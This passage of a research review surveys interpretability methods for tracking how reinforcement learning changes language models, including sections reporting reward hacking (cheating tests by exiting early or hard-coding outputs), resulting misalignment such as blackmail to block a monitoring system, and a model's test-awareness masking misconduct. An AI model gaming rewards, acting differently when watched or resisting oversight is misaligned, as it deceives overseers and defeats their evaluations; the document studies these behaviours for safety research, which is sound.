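Du and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already solve the problems that RL seemed to make solvable. They used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RL, when always choosing its most likely next token, but right after RL. Given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each problem, the model without RL solved all 29. This fits the view that RL makes existing abilities more reliable, but the test was easy to pass because the model without RL already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average.

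### The arithmetic features

The most informative result concerns a set of features that Du and colleagues call R. They looked for features that were strong in the base model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics problems from trivial ones, grew stronger on several mathematics benchmarks, and were prominent late in the model's answers. They name six features in the set but do not give its full size.

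They then removed R from the RL-trained model by subtracting each feature's contribution wherever it fired. Lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing seven formatting features changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, and removing random sets of the same size as R had almost no effect. Without R, the model still wrote solutions that looked orderly, but it copied numbers wrongly and made mistakes in intermediate steps. Its scores on logic puzzles, science questions and general-knowledge questions barely changed, so R seems to matter for arithmetic in particular.

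The random control is better than anything in the studies by Shi and colleagues or Park and colleagues, but it matches R only in the number of features. The researchers chose R partly because its features are prominent in the model's answers. Random features from a dictionary of 12,288 fire much less often, so removing them disturbs the model less. A fairer control would remove the same total amount of activation, as Fujisawa and Kondo's did. The formatting set partly addresses this problem, though the researchers do not report how strongly its features fired.

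Next, the researchers tried to give the base model the same ability. Adding R's directions at every token did not work. Holding the features at a chosen strength raised accuracy by only 6 points at the best setting, 0.75, while RL raised it by about 34 points. Although the RL-trained model depends on R, switching R on in the base model reproduces little of RL's gain.

Du and colleagues attribute this to how R behaves as the models write. R stays active throughout the answer in the RL-trained model but fades in the base model. They conclude that R reflects a computation the model must sustain, which a fixed direction cannot replace.

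Suppose, for example, that the model is multiplying 48 by 7. Attention heads have to find the two numbers, and other components have to work out 56, carry the 5 and add it to 28. A feature in R might be strong (say 0.9) while the model writes a digit of the result and weak (say 0.1) in between. Holding it at 0.75 everywhere would make it too weak at the digits and too strong elsewhere, and would not indicate which digit to write. Removing the feature could still ruin the answer, because the result may depend on a signal that passes through it.

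A simpler explanation is that the intervention came too late in the network. If earlier layers do the arithmetic, activating features at layer 27 can't start it. The intervention can affect later calculations only through the tokens the model writes and through attention in any remaining layer. Activating related features at an earlier layer, such as layer 13, might have worked better. The failure at layer 27 therefore doesn't rule out that a fixed direction could trigger the computation.

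R may also fade in the base model because of what that model writes. If its answer drifts away from calculation, arithmetic features will have less to respond to. Running both models on the same written solution would distinguish between the two explanations. If R stayed equally active in both, RL would have changed what the model writes more than its ability to sustain the computation. Researchers could also record R's strength at each token in the RL-trained model, then set R to those values in the base model on the same text. This would test whether matching R's changes over time works where a constant value fails.

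The size of the failure is uncertain too. Across several short RL runs, lenient accuracy on GSM8K rose by only 1 to 10 points, so the gain of about 34 points must come from a different run or a different way of scoring. If part of that gain came from better formatting, the arithmetic features could not have recovered that part. The effect of removing R on GSM8K also varies, from 11.6 points in one comparison to 30 in another and 34 to 37 in a third. A drop of 37 points is impossible from a starting accuracy of 35.8%. Du and colleagues mention using both an official scoring protocol and a more permissive internal one, but they do not label these results with the protocol used.

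Under the official protocol, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the same as the RL-trained model's 76.0% without examples. The base model can therefore do most of the arithmetic that GSM8K requires when it is given worked examples. On MATH-500, examples raised its accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the 61.4% reached after RL. Measuring whether worked examples also keep R active would directly test the sustained-computation account.

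R is an awkward case for model diffing. Its features exist in the base model, so a search for model-specific features would probably miss them. The six R features that the researchers name are also not among those they highlight for large drift. An auditor who ranked features by drift at the end of the prompt would have first found features for paragraph breaks and LaTeX delimiters. The researchers found R by looking at correct answers, hard problems and the later parts of solutions.

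### Changes the shared SAE could miss

The SAE leaves 52% of the variance in activations unexplained for the base model and 54% for the last checkpoint. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders left about 18% unexplained, although on different models and text. Du and colleagues treat the small increase during training as a sign that the dictionary remained sound, but it could equally come from something new that the dictionary does not capture. Their claim that RL changed little applies only to the roughly half of the variance that the SAE explains.

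Like the comparison by Shi and colleagues, this one measures drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its solution, so it cannot show how the model checks a result 300 tokens later. The researchers also describe training the SAE on activations from this position, then use it to interpret the tokens of the answer. The SAE may therefore lack features for states that arise only in the middle of a solution.

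Another SAE might not find the same features. Du and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the same activations. Across the sparse types, the directions of the most amplified features matched with an average cosine similarity of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. That is well above chance but still a weak match, since 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. All five types showed the same general pattern of stronger formatting and weaker problem content.

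That pattern also appeared in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the effects of removing features were inconclusive at both sizes. The causal evidence therefore comes only from models with 1.5 billion parameters.

In one of their training runs, anyone who prompted the model only with new problems would have missed the most striking change from RL. On its training problems, the model's average answer shrank from 205 tokens to 9, while the reward stayed high. It had learned to give a bare answer inside the tags. On new problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and R stayed active.

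The abstract also announces a synthetic benchmark, with target features known in advance, to test whether RL can create new features. The September 2026 version of the paper reports no results from it. This experiment could have shown whether Fixed-SAE Track detects a new feature when one exists. Without it, the failure to find new features may be due to the method's limits as much as to a lack of new features in the model.

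### Dictionaries that change with the model

Using a fixed dictionary means assuming that each feature's direction stays the same. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that lets the directions change. Each checkpoint's SAE starts as a copy of the previous checkpoint's trained SAE and continues training on the new activations. Features usually keep the same number from one SAE to the next, and each later SAE needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

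This works if the activations change little between checkpoints. Under simplified assumptions, Xu and colleagues show that one training step changes an activation by at most

η × L × G

where η is the learning rate, G is the largest possible gradient, and L measures how strongly activations respond to changes in the weights. RL typically uses low learning rates, which should help, although the total possible change grows with the number of steps between checkpoints.

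Xu and colleagues applied the method to the pretraining of small models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Most features formed gradually. Their directions often kept turning after their meanings had settled, so under a fixed dictionary a feature could appear to weaken when it was only turning. Nobody has shown that features turn as much during RL, which usually changes a model far less than pretraining does.

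Du and colleagues object that SAE-Track is poorly suited to finding new features because each dictionary inherits its features from the last. A new concept therefore has to take over an existing feature, whose number then stands for something else. Xu and colleagues did see features change meaning this way. Continued training can also move features by itself, an effect that the null-step control described earlier measures. Xu and colleagues report experiments suggesting that their method did not produce the convergence they saw.

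A crosscoder can use one list of features for every checkpoint while letting each feature's direction change between checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 pretraining snapshots of Pythia, a family of open models. A feature's decoder norm at each snapshot indicates how far the feature has developed. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature in each snapshot. The classifiers' errors fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

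Most features began to form around step 1,000 of the 143,000 steps. Those that existed both before and after this point turned by almost 90 degrees. Afterwards they turned more slowly, and most lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. On a task that involved matching verbs to their subjects, three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training.

*Crosscoding Through Time* gives a clearer example of a feature that comes and goes. Its crosscoders cover three checkpoints at a time, chosen where accuracy or activations changed sharply. In Pythia 1B, a feature for the letters "man" had 52% of its total effect on a grammar task after 1 billion tokens of training, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion. Another feature, for compound nouns, had almost all its effect at the middle checkpoint.

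The main disadvantage of a crosscoder is its size, because it needs a separate encoder and decoder for each snapshot. Ge and colleagues' largest crosscoder had 98,304 features, and the model's vectors have 768 entries, so each snapshot requires about 150 million weights. All 32 snapshots require 4.8 billion, thirty times as many as the model itself has. The SAE of Du and colleagues needs about 38 million weights, however many checkpoints it covers.

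The two designs also miss different changes. A crosscoder can track a feature whose direction changes, but it gives the feature one strength for all the checkpoints, which would hide the fading of R in the base model. A fixed SAE can measure R separately in each model but cannot follow a change in direction. For an RL run with few checkpoints, it would be practical to use both.

### Feature comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

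The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also describes how Anthropic used a fixed dictionary to audit a large commercial model. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it reconstructed other snapshots about equally well. They then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model.

Feature strengths hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining, but they changed a lot on ordinary chat questions. Those changes were mostly in features for the format of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human", which resembles what Du and colleagues found in a much smaller model. The most revealing changes appeared on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct, where features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that grew most.

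On one set of these scenarios, the researchers took measurements only on the prompts, so both snapshots processed the same text. The increase there could not have come from the final model's remarks about being tested. It suggests that the final model was more inclined to represent the situation as artificial.

They tested this by suppressing such features, along with other directions related to being tested, in 100 scenarios. Without intervention, the final model mentioned that it might be in a test over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppression made it mention this less often, and for some directions misconduct rose to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct. Misconduct increased more in the earlier snapshot. At their natural strengths, the features only weakly predicted which of the earlier snapshot's answers would involve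 misconduct, so they explain a small part of its behaviour.

Anthropic used the same dictionary to find a change and to show that the change affected behaviour. Most of the academic studies did not do both. But the researchers do not attribute the change to RL or to any other part of post-training. They already suspected that the model had become better at recognizing tests, and they chose scenarios where this would show. With the same scenarios, they would probably have missed an ability to use some new tool.

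In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. This finding describes the finished model, not how it changed during training.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two limitations that apply to any fixed dictionary. The SAE analyses used early versions of the model, which may not represent the final one, and the effects of individual features can change during post-training. A feature may keep its number, direction and typical strength while later layers learn to use it differently. Drift would then be zero despite the change. To detect it, researchers would have to repeat the same steering or ablation experiment at each checkpoint and compare the results.

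## Abrupt changes during a training run

A model can change a great deal between checkpoints, so repeating an experiment at every checkpoint helps only if they were saved around the time it changes. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and Park and colleagues looked for attention heads every 100 steps.

### What widely spaced checkpoints miss

If a model learns to check its sums at step 130 and still does so at step 600, comparing the first and last checkpoints will capture that change. But the comparison cannot show when the change happened or what preceded it, such as a feature for errors that grew stronger before the model began to correct them. It also misses temporary changes, such as the heads that joined the circuit under GRPO and later dropped out.

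Suppose a transition takes w steps, there are s steps between checkpoints, and the transition is equally likely to start at any point. If w is smaller than s, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside the transition is

w / s

If a transition lasts ten steps and checkpoints are saved every 50 steps, the chance that a checkpoint falls inside the transition is 10/50, or one in five. Otherwise, researchers have only one checkpoint from before the transition and one from after it, and cannot tell a ten-step jump from a steady change over 50 steps. The same calculation applies to a temporary state, which may leave no trace if no checkpoint falls inside it.

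A single checkpoint inside a transition shows that the model passed through an intermediate state, but it takes several to show the order in which its parts changed.

| Steps between checkpoints | Chance of catching a ten-step transition midway | Average number of checkpoints inside it | Checkpoints in a 600-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 6 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.2 | 12 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 60 |
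| 5 | 100% | 2 | 120 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 600 |

This matters for Du and colleagues' finding that about 86% of feature amplification was complete by step 50. They had no checkpoint between the base model and step 50, so they could not have detected a transition that began and ended in that interval. The 86% figure is consistent with very different histories. If the features grew quickly at first and then steadily more slowly, they would have reached half their final amplification by about step 18. They could equally have remained unchanged until step 30 and then grown mostly over the next ten steps. Nine extra checkpoints, one every five steps up to step 45, would have distinguished these cases.

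Du and colleagues also report that formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly. Their checkpoints can support this for the run as a whole, but not for the first 50 steps, when most of the amplification happened.

### Sudden success after a long plateau

RL can produce abrupt jumps in performance. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems. The paper's main test comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128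 attempts at each.

GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that each program passed. This reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, when hardly any program passed all its tests. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose abruptly, and reached 100% by the end of training.

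In a second experiment, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, for example inside a rotating box. It could already solve a few of the easiest problems, so training used the pass-or-fail reward from the start. Success on the training problems stayed near zero, then jumped to about 70% around step 200 of 300.

Sun and colleagues call these jumps "grokking", a term for when a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to generalize. The resemblance is loose, since the model on the plateau was still failing its training problems and had not memorized their solutions.

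GRPO itself probably makes such jumps steeper. At each step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, and a puzzle taught it something only if some programs passed and others failed. If each program has a 0.1% chance of passing, the expected number of puzzles with at least one success is

48 × (1 − 0.999¹⁶) ≈ 0.8

At a 5% chance it is about 27. A small early improvement therefore gives the model far more to learn from at each step, which speeds up the next improvement.

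Another experiment suggests that what a model learns before the jump determines whether a jump occurs. The researchers trained the model on easier puzzles first instead of rewarding partial success. With a curriculum that included colour-pattern matching puzzles, the model mastered the target puzzles. When the researchers replaced these with puzzles of similar difficulty that treat the colours as binary digits, the model got stuck at a low success rate. Training on the pattern-matching puzzles may have built components that the model needs to solve the target puzzles. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's success rate stayed at zero when the researchers rewarded partial success.

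Sun and colleagues tracked rewards and success rates but did not examine features or circuits before or after the jump. The network may have reorganized during the jump, or it may have acquired the necessary parts during the plateau and only later combined them reliably enough to pass every test. Applying a fixed SAE to checkpoints from the plateau could help distinguish these explanations. In the second case, features for parts of the colour sequence should grow stronger long before the success rate rises.

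### The onset of reward hacking

For safety, the most important abrupt change so far is the start of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in the company's programming environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. Anthropic's models and environments are private, so other researchers have built open versions of the experiment.

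Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose test cases they had deliberately made wrong. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran or hard-coding the expected outputs. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

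Each run lasted 24 steps, less than half the gap between two of Du and colleagues' checkpoints. Comparing the first and last models would not show whether hacking or misalignment came first. Some runs started from a model fine-tuned on invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. In nearly all of these runs, the model was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, and misalignment then stayed flat until the end. Jose and Stastny explain that the model stops changing once every attempt at a problem succeeds by cheating. Each run therefore contains roughly enough updates towards hacking for one transition, whenever that transition occurs.

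Their curves average several runs. If the runs start hacking at different steps, the averaged curve rises more gradually than the curve for any single run. Aligning the runs at the step where each first hacks half the time would show the order of events more clearly.

The experiment also produced two models that are useful to compare in a feature diff, one trained with a sentence in its prompt saying that hacking was acceptable and one trained without it. Both learned to hack, but the model trained with the sentence was only about as misaligned as models that had never learned to hack. A feature that grows in both models is probably related to hacking, while one that grows only in the model trained without the sentence is a better candidate for the cause of the wider misbehaviour.

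The link between hacking and misalignment is less reliable in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Most of their models learned to hack, but only some became clearly more misaligned, and giving them permission to hack did not clearly reduce misalignment. They measured misalignment throughout training in only one run. In the others, they measured it at a single checkpoint, picked by hand just after hacking peaked, so most of their results don't show when misalignment appeared.

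In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues also saw the model learn to hack, then collapse to almost no reward, then learn to hack again, more robustly than before. A diff of the first and last checkpoints would show the second period of hacking but not the first period or the collapse. They have no explanation for this pattern and say it may be only a fault of the training process.

Both teams measured behaviour but did not track features or circuits through the onset. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work that found that features for misaligned personas control emergent misalignment. Researchers could track those features step by step while a model learns to hack. Golechha and colleagues have released model checkpoints, so some of this work would not require new training runs.

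### Nearly straight paths through the weights

Measurements of the weights suggest a smoother process. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, took the change ΔW that RL made to each weight matrix and broke it down into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a matrix's change responds to one input direction v and writes in one output direction u, with strength σ. Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest part for each matrix, a "rank-1" change, scaled it up to the size of the full change, and added it to the base model. The resulting models averaged 99% of the RL-trained models' accuracy. Models trained by SFT or distillation needed many more parts.

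The researchers then tracked the direction u₁ across checkpoints and reported that it changed almost linearly. They measured this with R², the share of variation that a linear fit explains. In their introduction, they report a value above 0.96, but also an average of 0.914 across their experiments.

These figures are weaker evidence about abrupt changes than they seem. The fit relates u₁ to the model's accuracy at each checkpoint, not to the number of training steps. If the direction and the accuracy both jumped at step 200, R² could still be 1. The fitting method, partial least squares, also searches for the combination of u₁'s entries that best tracks accuracy. u₁ typically has thousands of entries, far more than the number of checkpoints, so even random directions could fit well unless the researchers test the fit on checkpoints they left out.

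As a harder test, Cai and colleagues used the early part of a run to estimate the final rank-1 change, then built the predicted model without further training. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with GRPO and two other RL algorithms. The last column is the predicted model's improvement divided by the improvement from completing the training.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | Predicted from the first 40% | After full training | Remaining gain recovered |
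|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 99% |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 47% |

Predictions from the first 10% of training recovered between 33% and 46% of the remaining gain. The direction of later training is therefore partly visible early on, though more so for some algorithms than others.

None of these three runs had a plateau like the one in Manufactoria. After a tenth of the training, the models already solved between 57% and 70% of the MATH-500 problems. The results do not show whether the weights follow a straight path when a model fails almost every problem for hundreds of steps. Attention matrices followed the linear pattern less closely than MLPs did. Cai and colleagues think the attention updates may be noisier, but we would also expect a poorer fit if attention heads came into use and then dropped out again.

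### How gradual changes can produce a jump

A steady change in the weights can still cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices in a row, and at each one the model gives a score to the right choice and a score to a wrong one. RL raises the gap between the two scores by 0.02 at every step, from −3 to 5. If the model samples its choices, the chance of a correct one is

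p = exp(gap) / (1 + exp(gap))

and the chance of solving the whole problem is p²⁰.

| Training step | Score gap | Chance of one correct choice | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | Practically zero |
| 100 | −1 | 27% | Practically zero |
| 200 | 1 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 250 | 2 | 88% | 8% |
| 300 | 3 | 95% | 38% |
| 350 | 4 | 98% | 70% |
| 400 | 5 | 99% | 87% |

The success rate stays below 1% for more than half of the run and then climbs to 70% within about 130 steps, although the score gap grows at the same rate throughout. The model almost never produces a complete solution early in the run, so something else must drive the gap's early growth. In Manufactoria, the reward for partial success could drive it at first, and so could easier problems in the same training set.

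Cai and colleagues have more direct evidence that accuracy is not proportional to distance along a straight path. They added the rank-1 change to the base model at different strengths. Performance rose rapidly at first and peaked at about 0.7 of the standard strength.

A feature diff may or may not show a change before the jump. If a feature's strength follows the score gap, it grows by the same amount between consecutive checkpoints, and 50-step spacing does little harm. But features can also have thresholds. The MLP unit in the earlier backtracking example can fire only if its threshold is below 2. If RL lowers the threshold steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 over 400 steps, the unit starts to fire only after step 200. A diff of the residual stream at step 190 would show no change, although the weights would be almost halfway to their final values.

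### Early signs of a failing run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw a training run going wrong before the problem showed in its reward. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-235B-A22B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They compared two runs of 25 steps, with 128 games at each step. One run kept improving and the other levelled off, though the two earned similar rewards until step 9.

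The researchers gave transcripts of the games to a different model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and applied a public SAE with about 262,000 features to its activations. They then trained a simple classifier on 20 of these features to tell which run a game came from. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.8 at step 6 and close to 1 after step 9. This result was due to a single feature, which fired when the player correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The player learned to use this tool from step 6 in the successful run and never learned to use it in the other.

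This warning comes three steps early, but it is based on only two runs. Any two training runs differ in some way, so separating these two with a classifier doesn't establish that the difference predicts failure. Establishing that would require the same feature to separate successful from failed runs in a larger group. The researchers also knew which run had succeeded when they looked for the difference.

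The features come from a model that only reads the transcripts, so they describe what the player wrote. The study therefore shows that behaviour changed before reward did, but not that the trained model changed internally before its behaviour did. Running an SAE on the trained model's own activations would test whether something had shifted before step 6. Counting uses of the tool would have given the same warning without any SAE, but only if someone had thought to count them.

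The same method also found changes that could not be detected from the reward. Players earned 0.02 points for each message they sent during certain phases, and the model learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, although these earned nothing. Yan and colleagues confirmed both behaviors with a keyword search. In the successful run, features for empires and royal titles rose sharply at step 13, as the model began to play a Napoleon-style emperor.

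Many of the SAE's findings were less useful than they looked. The researchers turned features into short descriptions of how play had changed and asked 32 volunteers to judge which of two passages came from later in training. A description about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points.

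### The cost of denser checkpoints

RL produces transcripts at every step, so monitoring them this way doesn't require extra checkpoints, but studying the model's internal features does. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained takes about 3 gigabytes. Saving one every 50 steps for 600 steps takes 36 gigabytes, and saving one at every step takes 1.8 terabytes, which is manageable. A full checkpoint of a 235-billion-parameter model takes 470 gigabytes, so saving one at every step of even a 25-step run would take almost 12 terabytes.

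Training with LoRA greatly reduces this, because researchers need to save only the small added weights. Yan and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 32. At that rank, LoRA adds 262,144 weights for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which is 1.6% of the matrix's own 16.8 million.

Analysis takes less compute if one dictionary serves every checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* covers 100 to 160 checkpoints per model, each measured on the same 115 neutral prompts with a frozen SAE of 256 features. For RL, rather than supervised fine-tuning, researchers would probably have to replace the neutral prompts with transcripts of several thousand tokens, which would take considerably more compute.

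Developers could also space checkpoints unevenly. The results of Du and colleagues are a reason to save many in the first 50 steps. Later, a developer could save every step but keep only the latest 50 checkpoints, and stop deleting old ones when the reward or a monitored feature starts to change. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 50 checkpoints would take up about 150 gigabytes. They would cover a three-step warning like the one in Diplomacy but not the start of a 450-step plateau, so the developer should also keep every tenth checkpoint permanently.

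If researchers didn't save checkpoints during the jump, they can restart training from the last one before it and save more often. Repeating 50 steps of a 600-step run takes about a twelfth of the original compute. They also need the optimizer's internal state, which usually takes up more space than the model. Because RL samples its answers at random, the jump may come at a different step in the repeat, or not at all, which would show how much the timing depends on chance.

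Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to mix the weights of two neighbouring checkpoints. If the path between them is nearly straight, an equal mix approximates the model at some point in between. Zhu and colleagues similarly applied only part of an RL update. Mixing can show how far along the path a behaviour appears, but it cannot recover a temporary state, because it uses only the weights of the two checkpoints.

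More checkpoints also produce more false alarms. With 12,288 features and 600 steps, a feature could seem to jump in over seven million places, and some features will seem to jump by chance near the moment when the reward rises. Researchers could repeat the run with several random seeds and keep only the features that jump at the same point relative to the rise in reward each time. They could then remove those features from the checkpoint just after the jump and see whether the new behaviour disappears.
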